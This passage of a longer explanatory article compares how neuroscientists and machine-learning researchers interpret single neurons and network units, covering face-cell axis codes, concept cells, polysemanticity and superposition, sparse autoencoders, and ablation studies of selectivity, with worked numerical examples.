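Objects can add information that faces alone don't provide. Suppose a site's firing rate is 10 + 5R + 3E, where R measures how round the main shape is and E measures how strongly dark spots stand out on it. Faces are all fairly round, so R hardly changes from one face to another, and an experimenter who shows only faces can't estimate its weight. R varies a great deal across a collection with rulers, plates and keyboards. An experimenter who searched only for the best stimulus would find a face and might never test objects such as plates.

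Vinken's result supports a *domain-general* account of the inferotemporal cortex, in which each cell responds to the same features in every image and faces happen to score highly on the features that drive face cells. In the *domain-specific* account, the brain first detects that an image is a face and then analyses it with features reserved for faces. One reason to believe the domain-specific account is that people discriminate parts of a face best when they see them in a whole, upright face.

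A model could correctly predict that a site responds more to faces than to objects but fail to predict which of two faces it responds to more, because all faces are similar compared with the full range of possible images.

### An axis instead of a favourite face

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, had already studied how face cells respond to different faces. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (the positions of the eyes, mouth and other landmarks) and 25 for its appearance, meaning the colouring and texture that remain once differences in shape are removed. Each face is then a point in a 50-dimensional space. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the rule they found as

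r = c·f + c₀,

where r is the cell's response, f is the list of numbers for the face, c₀ is a constant and c is the cell's *preferred axis*, the direction in which its response rises fastest.

With only two features, a cell might follow r = 20 + 6f₁ + 3f₂, where f₁ is the spacing of the eyes and f₂ is the width of the face, both measured from the average face. Faces at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, −2) all produce a response of 26, although the second is wide with average eye spacing and the third is narrow with eyes set far apart. In the full space, 49 independent directions leave the response unchanged. To check this, Chang and Tsao generated faces that looked very different and found that they evoked identical responses in single cells.

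The response of such a cell keeps rising as a face moves further along the axis, so the most effective face is the most extreme one that the experimenters can draw. A cell tuned to one person's face would respond less as the face moved past that person's features. As for any linear unit, the best face under a cap on the size of f points exactly along c, so it reveals the cell's tuning to someone who knows that the rule is linear, but someone who doesn't might conclude that the cell is tuned to that particular face.

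A single cell's firing rate therefore can't identify the face, but the rates of many cells with different axes together can. The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces* shows the faces the monkey saw next to the ones the researchers reconstructed from the activity of 205 neurons.

In a commentary, Rossion and Taubert (2017) call the one-neuron-per-face alternative a straw man, since physiologists had long before proposed that populations of cells represent faces. That is a fair objection to the claim that Chang and Tsao overturned an established view, but it doesn't affect their measurement. Later evidence from other face stimuli also fits a weighted sum. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* describes an experiment that swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of different macaques in photorealistic images. Neurons in two anterior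 patches responded mainly to local features and showed little selectivity for combinations, as expected if the eyes contribute the same amount whatever the mouth looks like.

### A code that changes within a tenth of a second

If each face cell has a single axis, experimenters should find the same one whether they use faces or other objects. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested this in three macaques. In the main experiment, they showed 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects for 150 milliseconds each. They described every image by 60 numbers calculated from its activations in AlexNet, and fitted one axis to each cell's responses to faces and another to its responses to objects.

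They first averaged each response from 50 to 220 milliseconds after the image appeared. A cell's face axis and object axis were almost unrelated, and neither explained any of the variation in the cell's responses to the other category. The object axes of different cells pointed in similar directions, towards the part of the space that contains faces, while the face axes pointed in many directions.

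A neuron's face and object axes could match poorly simply because a model fitted to one kind of image often fails on another. Shi and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis on face-selective units from AlexNet, which have a single axis by construction. Those units' face and object axes were correlated, so the method could have detected a shared axis in the neurons if they had one.

They then repeated the measurement in 20-millisecond windows and found that the face axis did resemble the object axis at first, from 50 to 100 milliseconds. At around 100 milliseconds, the face axis changed across the population in less than 20 milliseconds, while the object axis stayed the same throughout. In 62% of the cells in the middle patch they studied, the face axis reversed direction in the two dimensions that account for most of the variation among images, so faces that had evoked stronger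 responses than other faces now evoked weaker ones. The cells also became sensitive to finer details. One, for example, began to distinguish faces by features such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the chin.

These figures come from the 151 of 563 recorded neurons in that patch that were selective for faces and whose responses the linear model could predict. The other animals and a second patch gave similar results. The reversal came later in the second patch, so signals sent back from there are unlikely to have caused the reversal in the first. Shi and colleagues suspect that local connections between neurons cause it, and showed in a model that simple mutual inhibition can reverse an axis.

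A strong response is not enough to cause the switch. The 100 most effective objects evoked a response 1.29 times as large as the 100 least effective faces did, but only the faces triggered the switch. Pictures of animal bodies without faces did not trigger it either, although the cells responded more strongly to them than to some faces. Another puzzle about the name "face cell" is that face-selective neurons respond to the part of a scene where a body indicates that a face ought to be, even if something else is there (*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*). A cell can evidently respond strongly to such a cue without entering its face-specific state. Many neurons outside the face patches, in recordings that targeted a body patch and two other areas, showed a weaker and less consistent switch for their preferred stimuli.

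The domain-general account is therefore right about the cells' responses to objects and the first part of their response to faces. It explains how Vinken's group could predict a preference for faces from responses to objects alone, because the object axes point towards faces. The domain-specific account is right about the later part of the response to faces, when the cells encode faces with features that they don't use for objects. The neuroscientist Shahab Bakhtiari says in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) that the two theories described the same thing at different times.

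Shi and colleagues interpret the switch as a change from detecting a face to telling faces apart. When they reconstructed faces from the recordings, early responses gave better results than later ones if they used few cells, but worse results if they used many. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on late ones. The evidence that later activity carries more information about identity is strong, but it is less certain that this is the purpose of the switch. Johannes Fahrenfort, who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that the switch could also reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience.

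Because of the switch, maximizing a cell's average rate can produce an image that is optimal for neither the early code nor the later one, and more recording time won't solve this. Suppose a cell's rate is 40 + 10d in the early period and 20 − 6d + 8e in the later one, where d measures how typical of faces an image is and e measures a finer facial feature. If both periods last equally long, the average rate is 30 + 2d + 4e. With the norm of (d, e) capped at 1, a search on the average ends at about (0.45, 0.89), whereas the best input is (1, 0) for the early code and (−0.6, 0.8) for the later one. The search increases d even though increasing d lowers the later response.

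Ponce and colleagues counted spikes from 70 to 200 milliseconds, a window that covers both periods. Experimenters could run separate searches for early and late spikes, though each score would be noisier because it would be based on fewer spikes. They would also need to know whether the evolved images trigger the switch at all. Shi and colleagues found that dog faces had variable effects and illusory faces had weak ones, so an image that people rate at 1.6 out of 5 for faceness may leave the cell in its early state. If so, adding the details that distinguish one face from another would barely raise the score, which might help explain why Bardon's images look so unlike faces.

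### Concept cells in the human brain

The strongest case for naming a neuron after a person comes from the human medial temporal lobe, a region beyond the visual areas that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from patients with electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. Some neurons responded to very different pictures of one person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, and a few also responded to the person's written name. Researchers call these neurons concept cells.

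A written name shares no visual features with a face, so the axis code can't explain such a response. *Simple and complex cells revisited* describes a possible sequence in which the inferotemporal cortex first represents a face by its features, and the medial temporal lobe then combines that information with other knowledge to form a concept of the person.

Even here, the name can be too narrow, because experimenters can test only a small fraction of the people a patient knows. Suppose a neuron responds to 1% of those people and the experimenters show 80 of them. The neuron has a 55% chance of responding to at least one and a 36% chance of responding to exactly one. So about two thirds of such neurons that responded to anybody would seem to stand for a single person, although each would respond to 100 of the 10,000 people a patient might recognise.

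*Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (2025) offers a different account of some neurons in the same areas. Cao, Wang and colleagues recorded 3,581 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus across four experiments with 19 patients. Some responded to faces from one region of a feature space, regardless of whose faces they were, so two strangers who look alike would both activate such a neuron.

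A neuron of this kind could easily be mistaken for a concept cell. Photographs of the same person tend to lie close together in a feature space, so if the test set contains many photographs of a few celebrities, the neuron's region may include photographs of only one of them. Adding photographs of unfamiliar people who look like that celebrity would expose the mistake. A response to the celebrity's written name would be evidence for a concept cell, since a face space does not contain written words. The two findings are compatible if the medial temporal lobe contains both kinds of neuron. Cao's feature neurons may be an intermediate step between seeing a face and recognising the person.

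A neuron tuned to a bounded region also differs from one tuned to an axis because it has a preferred kind of face, and its response should fall if the face becomes too extreme. A best stimulus would describe this neuron better than it describes a macaque face cell, but the stimulus would still show a type of appearance rather than a person.

### Supposed object detectors in networks

Feedforward image classifiers like AlexNet process an image in one pass, so their units can't change what they encode partway through a response. Researchers can also test these units on every photograph in a large labelled dataset. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) did so in *Are there any "object detectors" in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They compared several measures of a unit's selectivity for an object category, including people's interpretations of optimised images.

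Two of the common measures, *precision* and *class-conditional mean activity selectivity*, were misleadingly high. Precision is the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to one category. The selectivity measure compares the unit's average activation for one category with its average for everything else, using the same formula as Bardon's face index.

Precision and the index can both be high for a unit that would make a poor detector. Suppose a dataset has a million photographs, 1,000 of which show butterflies. A unit's activation is 20 for 100 of the butterflies, 10 for 10,000 photographs of other things, and 0 for the rest of the dataset. Its top 100 images are all butterflies, so its precision is 100%. Its average activation is 2 for butterflies and 0.1 for everything else, which gives an index of 0.90. Yet it misses 90% of the butterflies, and 99% of the photographs that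 activate it show something else.

Gale's group therefore preferred measures from signal detection theory. For any activation threshold, the *hit rate* is the share of the category's images that push the unit above it, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of other images that do. In AlexNet, even the most selective hidden units had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both. The group found the same problem in units of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers had described as object detectors. They concluded that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

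That conclusion applies only to the categories labeled in the datasets. A unit that responded to any fur would have a high false-alarm rate as a dog detector, and its low score would be due as much to the wrong name as to any lack of selectivity.

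## Units that respond to several unrelated things

For some units, no single name seems to fit. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, by Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), shows a GoogLeNet unit whose most activating natural images are a mixture of dog noses and metal poles. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* describes another that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*, a term that became common after *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020).

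### Mixed selectivity and polysemantic units

Neuroscientists use a related term, *mixed selectivity*, when a neuron's activation depends on several variables at once. Black and colleagues treat it as equivalent to polysemanticity. But work on mixed selectivity often concerns variables an experimenter sets, such as which object a monkey has seen and which task it must do. A neuron can be useful because it combines these variables.

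Suppose x is 1 for one object and 0 for another, y is 1 for one task and 0 for another, and the monkey should look left only when x and y differ. A downstream neuron that receives only x and y computes the total w₁x + w₂y + c. Whatever the weights, its totals for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the same number as its totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no threshold can separate the cases where the monkey should look left from the others. If the downstream neuron also receives input from a neuron with the activation xy, which fires only when x and y are both 1, it can compute x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when the monkey should look left and 0 otherwise. A neuron with the activation x + y wouldn't help, because the downstream neuron could already compute that sum.

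*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti and colleagues, 2013) and *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) argue for nonlinear mixtures of this kind.

The unit for dog noses and metal poles is different, because nobody knows of a decision for which it helps to group noses with poles. The mixture looks like a disadvantage, since later layers need other units to distinguish the two. Black and colleagues imagine a unit A that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a unit B that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If each of these produces an activation of 1, a car unit can compute A + B − 1.5 and replace negative totals with zero. A wheel then gives 0.5, and any of the other features alone gives 0. A cat's ear next to a dog's nose would also give 0.5, so the scheme works only if such combinations are rare.

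### Five features in two units

*Superposition* is the leading explanation for polysemantic units. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions in activation space, which has one axis for each unit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

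Suppose the features are wheels, fur, leaves, faces and letters, evenly spaced at 72°. The two units' activations are the cosine and sine of each feature's angle:

| Feature | Angle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fur | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Leaves | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Faces | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Letters | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

If an image may contain only one feature, at a strength of 1, the image that most activates unit 2 shows fur and no leaves, although leaves activate the unit 62% as strongly. If features can combine and their joint norm is capped at 1, the best image has fur at 0.85 and leaves at 0.53, with an activation of 1.12. However, a viewer might take the fur and leaves for parts of one strange object.

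The next layer can still recover fur by weighting the two units by 0.31 and 0.95. The total is 1 for fur, 0.31 for wheels or leaves, and −0.81 for faces or letters. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero leaves 0.69 for fur and nothing for the others. But if wheels and leaves appear together without fur, their total is 0.62, which leaves a false fur signal of 0.31. If features occur independently, wheels and leaves coincide in 1% of images when each occurs in 10%, and in 25% when each occurs in half. Superposition therefore works well only for features that are usually absent.

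Layers with more units can represent far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of what they found in toy models applies to real networks.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features, fur at 45° and leaves at 135°. Unit 2 responds equally to both, but the features are at right angles and don't outnumber the units, so rotating the axes by 45° separates them completely. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, which are perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation as possible, describe AlexNet better than its units do. Principal components cannot outnumber the units, so this result is evidence that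 AlexNet's units are a poor set of axes, but not that its features are in superposition.

### Several images for one unit

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed an early remedy in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). They took the photographs that activated a unit, grouped them by their activations in a late layer, averaged some of the photographs in each group, and started a separate search from each average. A unit for grocery stores could then have one optimised image of a shop front and another of shelves of produce.

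This can reveal features that a single search misses, but the researcher chooses the number of groups, and a clustering algorithm will divide the exemplars even if the unit has only one meaning. Searches from different starting points can also produce the same image. In the five-feature layer with a cap on the joint norm, a search for unit 2 that starts from leaves still ends at the same mixture of fur and leaves, because a linear unit has only one optimum. The searches produce different images only if the unit's nonlinearity or the image prior keeps the peaks separate, or if the search stops early.

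### Directions found by clustering

Instead of making more images for each unit, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues looked for directions that are easier to interpret than the units. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, they defined an interpretability index for a direction u as the average similarity between pairs of the five images that activate u most:

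II(u) = average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ).

A single unit is the special case in which u lies along one axis. The images are natural exemplars, although the group calls them maximally exciting images. The group measured similarity mainly with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a trained network, but also compared images by average colour and category label.

To check LPIPS against people, they had a computer take the forced-choice test from the 2023 study by Zimmermann's group, choosing the query image most similar, by LPIPS, to any of the nine strongly activating references. The computer's choices predicted people's choices fairly well in early layers of a ResNet-50, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance), and less well in later layers. The researchers therefore concentrated on an early layer, with 256 units, of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset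 of tiny images in ten categories.

They found directions with K-means clustering. The algorithm assigns each image to the cluster centre that best matches its pattern of activations, moves each centre to the average of its images' activations, and repeats. The centres had higher interpretability indices than both the units and the directions from three older methods, including principal component analysis. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made little difference. The centres also did better in the simulated forced-choice test, including when the images came from the middle of the activation range. Their advantage was largest when the computer compared images by colour and smallest when it used category labels.

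The group also added the activations of pairs of units. For most pairs, the images that most activated the sum were less alike than those that most activated the better of the two units alone. For a sizable minority they were more alike, including some pairs whose activations were uncorrelated.

Klindt and colleagues then applied the method to the Vinken group's recordings from the macaque inferotemporal cortex. Clusters formed around faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters, and the gain over single sites was at least as large as in the network. A second dataset contained the responses of 159 neurons in a face patch to 2,100 pictures of faces. Higgins and colleagues had concluded from these data in 2021 that single neurons encode separate, interpretable properties of faces. Using networks trained to separate such properties, Klindt and colleagues found that clusters matched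 the properties even better than single neurons did.

In human brain scans, clusters were easier to interpret than voxels, the small blocks of tissue whose activity a scanner measures. This held in every visual area of the one person analysed in detail. Clusters also matched better between people and between sessions, though this may be partly because averaging reduces noise. Since each voxel pools many neurons, a voxel that responds to several unrelated things doesn't show that any single neuron does.

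The main caveat is that clusters were easier to interpret than units even in an untrained network. Training did shift what the images in a cluster had in common, from simple properties such as colour towards object categories. The gap before training probably arises because similar pictures produce similar activations in almost any network, so a cluster of activations will contain similar pictures. The higher index therefore shows that clusters sort images more tidily than units do, but not that the network or the brain uses those clusters as features.

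### A test with people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared units with directions in three experiments with 481 people, reported in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes a layer's activations as sums of patterns with no negative parts. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, factorised the whole layer's activations to those photographs into ten patterns, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. People then did a forced-choice test with natural exemplars for either the unit or the pattern.

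| Network and test | Units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the matched versions, the weakly activating references came from categories similar to those of the strongly activating ones, which made it harder to succeed by elimination. Directions still had an advantage over units, and people did better with directions from deeper layers. The directions also influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the units did.

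The two networks' units did not differ significantly in how easy they were to interpret, but ResNet-50's directions looked easier to interpret than the other network's. They were also spread over more units, as one would expect if ResNet-50 relied more on superposition.

These results fit the view that a unit's exemplars contain several features and a direction isolates one. But each direction is one of ten patterns derived from the unit's own top images, so it may just be narrower than the unit. For example, if a unit responds to all fur, the exemplars for a long brown fur direction will look more alike than the unit's own, even though the unit is not polysemantic.

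### Visualizing the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions in a whole layer at once, and can find more of them than the layer has units. In its simplest version, it turns the layer's activations v into a list of feature activations z and then rebuilds v from them:

z = ReLU(E(v − b)), v̂ = Dz + b,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b to minimise

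‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ zₖ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises having many active features. Other versions keep only the K largest features and set the rest to zero. The idea of using few active features comes from neuroscience. As *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) recounts, Olshausen and Field showed in the 1990s that representing natural images with few active elements can account for the receptive fields of simple cells.

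For the layer with five features in two units, a successful autoencoder would learn one feature for each row of the table. Its fur feature would combine the units with weights of 0.31 and 0.95, subtract 0.31 and set negative results to zero, as the next layer did. A researcher can then maximise zₖ instead of a unit's activation, or rank photographs by zₖ. Leaves get their own image instead of being hidden by fur. *SALVE* includes a real example, a ResNet-18 feature whose optimised image contains round objects with the dimpled texture of golf balls. The search still finds only one high point of zₖ, and the image prior still affects the picture.

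*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* provides some of the strongest evidence for the method. Even when an autoencoder for CLIP had no more features than the layer had units, about 90% of its features scored better than the units on a measure of how similar their activating images were. The best features scored at least 0.57, compared with about 0.01 for the best units.

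Part of that gap may come from how the score is calculated. It rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then averages the similarity of all pairs of images, weighting each pair by the product of its two activations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show koalas and have a rescaled activation of 1, while one other image is at 0 and the remaining 989 are at 0.5. The pairs of koala images have a total weight of 45 out of about 127,000, so the score is almost the same as for random images. If all 990 images without koalas were at 0, the score would depend only on the koala images. The score is therefore higher when a unit responds weakly to other images, as well as when its top images are similar. Weak responses to other images are useful in a feature, but someone who looks only at the top images wouldn't see the difference, because the ten strongest images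 are the same in both cases.

Sparsity also makes the reconstruction less accurate. When the group allowed one active feature per image, the rebuilt activations captured 31% of the variance in the originals. With up to 50 active features, they captured 75%, but the features were less coherent. The group compromised on 20, which left a third of the variance missing. An image optimised for a feature can't show anything that the autoencoder left out.

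The learned features may also be a product of the training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that poor training settings can cause features to collapse, duplicate one another or absorb one another. For example, an animal feature might not activate for dogs because a separate dog feature already responds to them. The animal feature's exemplars would then contain no dogs, which would mislead a viewer. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that the same features will reappear. Colin's group used matrix factorisation in the study of units and directions partly because sparse autoencoders are sensitive to training settings, and partly because they can learn directions with negative parts, which can't occur in a layer whose activations are never negative.

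K-means, a simpler method, beat a sparse autoencoder on Klindt's index on some layers (−0.0159 against −0.0188 at best, where higher is better and the scale is arbitrary), although the autoencoder still beat the units. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that automated scores for learned features failed to separate trained transformers from random ones, a problem like the one in Klindt's control. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the feature.

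Even a correct direction may not have a fixed meaning. When Black and colleagues scaled up a layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar without changing their direction, the network's output changed to "cheetah" because the larger activations pushed units in later layers past their thresholds. Black and colleagues propose dividing activation space into regions within which the network behaves linearly, and interpreting those regions instead of directions. These regions are much harder to work with, because their number grows exponentially as units are added.

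### Sparse autoencoders on brain recordings

Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025), in *BrainExplore*, trained sparse autoencoders on brain scans of eight people who each saw about 10,000 photographs. They compared the resulting patterns with single voxels and with patterns from three older methods, including independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for patterns that vary independently. For each pattern, they took the 0.2% of images that activated it most and measured how many fitted each of about 1,300 descriptions, such as "open mouth". They counted a description as found if at least one pattern scored above 0.5 for it.

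The autoencoders found 104 descriptions on average from measured responses alone, compared with 42 for single voxels and 11 for ICA. When the group added responses that a model had predicted for 120,000 more photographs, the autoencoders' count rose to 219 and ICA's to 207, so most of the autoencoders' advantage over ICA disappeared.

The count also favours methods that produce many patterns, because each pattern is another chance to match a description. After removing near-duplicates, the group found about 9,000 interpretable patterns with autoencoders and 226 with ICA. The threshold is also lenient, because the score for a rare description can double, so matching a quarter of the top images may be enough. In the autoencoders' favour, their patterns were more compact in the brain, even though the training data did not include voxel locations. Wasserman and colleagues say that definitive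 validation of the new patterns will need targeted experiments.

Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to connect vision models with the brain, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025), or to interpret transformers trained on neural recordings. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) points out that such recordings lack a ready-made vocabulary like the words of a text. A researcher can read the words that activate a language feature, but a burst of spikes has no obvious meaning until someone links it to a stimulus or an action.

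### Unrelated features or one that people miss

A unit can also look polysemantic because people overlook what its exemplars have in common. *SALVE* describes a learned feature that activates for churches and petrol pumps. The photographs of both show tower-like shapes, but a list of labels would make the feature seem polysemantic. Nobody has found such a link between dog noses and metal poles, though both might contain, say, a bright highlight on a dark curved surface. Wang and Ponce preferred this kind of explanation for inferotemporal sites whose two evolved images looked different.

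Three findings suggest that human perception is part of the problem. In Klindt's network, clusters had their clearest advantage when the computer compared images by colour, which someone thinking about objects could easily ignore. In a 2026 study of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues found that people understood features better in models whose features were active in small, well-defined parts of an image. The correlation was 0.91 for locating a feature and 0.99 for how well people's descriptions fitted its exemplars, though with only six models these figures are imprecise. A feature spread over a whole scene may have one cause that people can't point to. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* found that a version of DINOv2 adjusted to match human similarity judgements was significantly easier to interpret than the original. The adjustment may have made the features simpler,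 or only closer to the way people sort images.

Tanaka's reduction method can help distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter would cut each exemplar down to the smallest part that still activates the unit, such as a nose or a pole, then draw only what the parts from both groups share. If the unit responds to a shared feature, the drawing should activate it about as strongly as the parts do. If it responds to two unrelated features, the drawing should have little effect, even though each part still activates the unit. A weak response to one drawing doesn't settle the question, because the experimenter may have drawn the wrong thing.

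Activations across the rest of the layer provide another way to test whether noses and poles activate a unit through one shared feature. If they do, the reduced parts should produce nearly the same pattern across the layer. In the five-feature example, strong leaves and weak fur can produce the same activation in unit 2, but they can be distinguished using both units, since fur produces (0.31, 0.95) and leaves produce (−0.81, 0.59). Whole photographs are unsuitable for this comparison because a dog and a pole differ in many other ways.

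In an artificial network, researchers can also multiply each earlier unit's activation by its weight to see which earlier units activate the unit being studied. If the unit detects a feature that noses and poles share, mostly the same earlier units should activate it for both. Different earlier units would suggest two features, but the unit could still have one meaning. For example, a unit for dogs' heads could receive left-facing and right-facing heads from different earlier units. Researchers would then need to check whether later layers treat the two inputs alike, which would mean that the network groups them into one category even though people see two.

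In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) alter learned features and watch how the model's behaviour changes. Their approach could show whether altering a suspected nose feature leaves the response to poles intact. Neuroscientists can run the reduction test and record many cells at once, but they can rarely trace a particular cell's inputs.

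## Selectivity and causal importance

A unit can respond to one thing only and still contribute nothing to what the system does. To find out whether selective units matter more than others, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used the class selectivity index, which has the same form as Bardon's face index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

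Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else has an index of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. The index is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates the unit.

The index is only a rough guide to how much a unit's activation reveals about an input's class. Suppose a unit's average activations for ten classes are 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 10. Its index is (10 − 5)/(10 + 5) = 0.33, although its activation could identify all ten classes if it varied little within each class.

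A high index also does not show that the system uses the unit. Suppose two identical units each give 8 for dogs and 2 for other things, so each has an index of 0.6. A later unit takes the larger of the two values and signals a dog if it is above 5. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, because the other supplies the same value, but if both are removed, the network never detects a dog. Later layers may also give a selective unit no weight. An edge detector in an early layer, by contrast, can have an index near 0 and still be needed for every class.

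### Removing units from image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time by fixing their output at zero, then measured how much worse the network did on test images. They used a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, each unit was a whole channel.

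In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In the later layers, where units are more selective, selectivity and damage were unrelated. Results for the ImageNet network were similar. Replacing the selectivity index with mutual information, which also counts a unit's information about several classes, gave much the same results.

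Morcos and colleagues concluded that analysing highly selective units, or finding the optimal inputs for single units, may be a misleading way to understand a network. But they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur, and they acknowledged that the result may not extend to features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy was the wrong measure of the damage caused by removing a unit. One example was a unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. The photographs that activated it most showed beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 23/365, or 0.06 points.

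Other units had effects like the bed unit's. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some of this could be chance, since the largest of 365 changes will usually look impressive. To check, the group removed random directions in the layer's activation space instead of units, and this did less damage to individual classes.

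Zhou and colleagues also found that selectivity was a poor predictor of overall damage, but it did predict the size of the largest loss in any one class. A simple classifier given a unit's selectivity for each class correctly predicted which class would suffer most for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

Classes also depended on more than one unit. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered to most classes, some to particular classes and some not at all.

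### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what happens to a network that learned its task with the unit in place. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They minimised

loss = classification error − α × (average SI),

so a negative α penalised selectivity and a positive α rewarded it. They left the output layer alone, because its units have to be selective for classes.

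For a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered the index to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. With α = −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as after ordinary training. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy much more. Even the smallest reward tested lowered the ResNet18's accuracy significantly, and the largest lowered it to about 25%.

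The penalty could shift selectivity from single units to combinations of them, as in the earlier two-unit layer where fur and leaves lay at 45° to the axes. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so these layers still had class-selective directions even when their individual units were less selective.

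These results show that a network can classify images well without very selective units, but not that an ordinarily trained network makes no use of the ones it has. The damage to recognition of bedrooms and waterfalls suggests that it does use them. Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it was important for learning in the first few passes through the data, so networks might keep some selectivity after it stops being useful.

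### Stimulating and silencing face cells

Neuroscientists can add or remove activity in a small region of a monkey's visual cortex, though they can't retrain the cortex with a penalty on selectivity. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, trained two macaques to judge whether a briefly shown, noisy picture was a face. On some trials they passed a weak current through an electrode in the inferotemporal cortex for 50 milliseconds. The current excites many neurons at once, so the experiment relied on face cells clustering together.

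They measured each site's preference for faces with d′, the difference between its average responses to faces and to other objects, divided by the typical standard deviation of those responses. Unlike the selectivity index, d′ accounts for variability. Average responses of 8 to faces and 2 to other objects give an index of 0.6 whatever the standard deviation, but they give a d′ of 2 if the standard deviation is 3 and 0.5 if it is 12.

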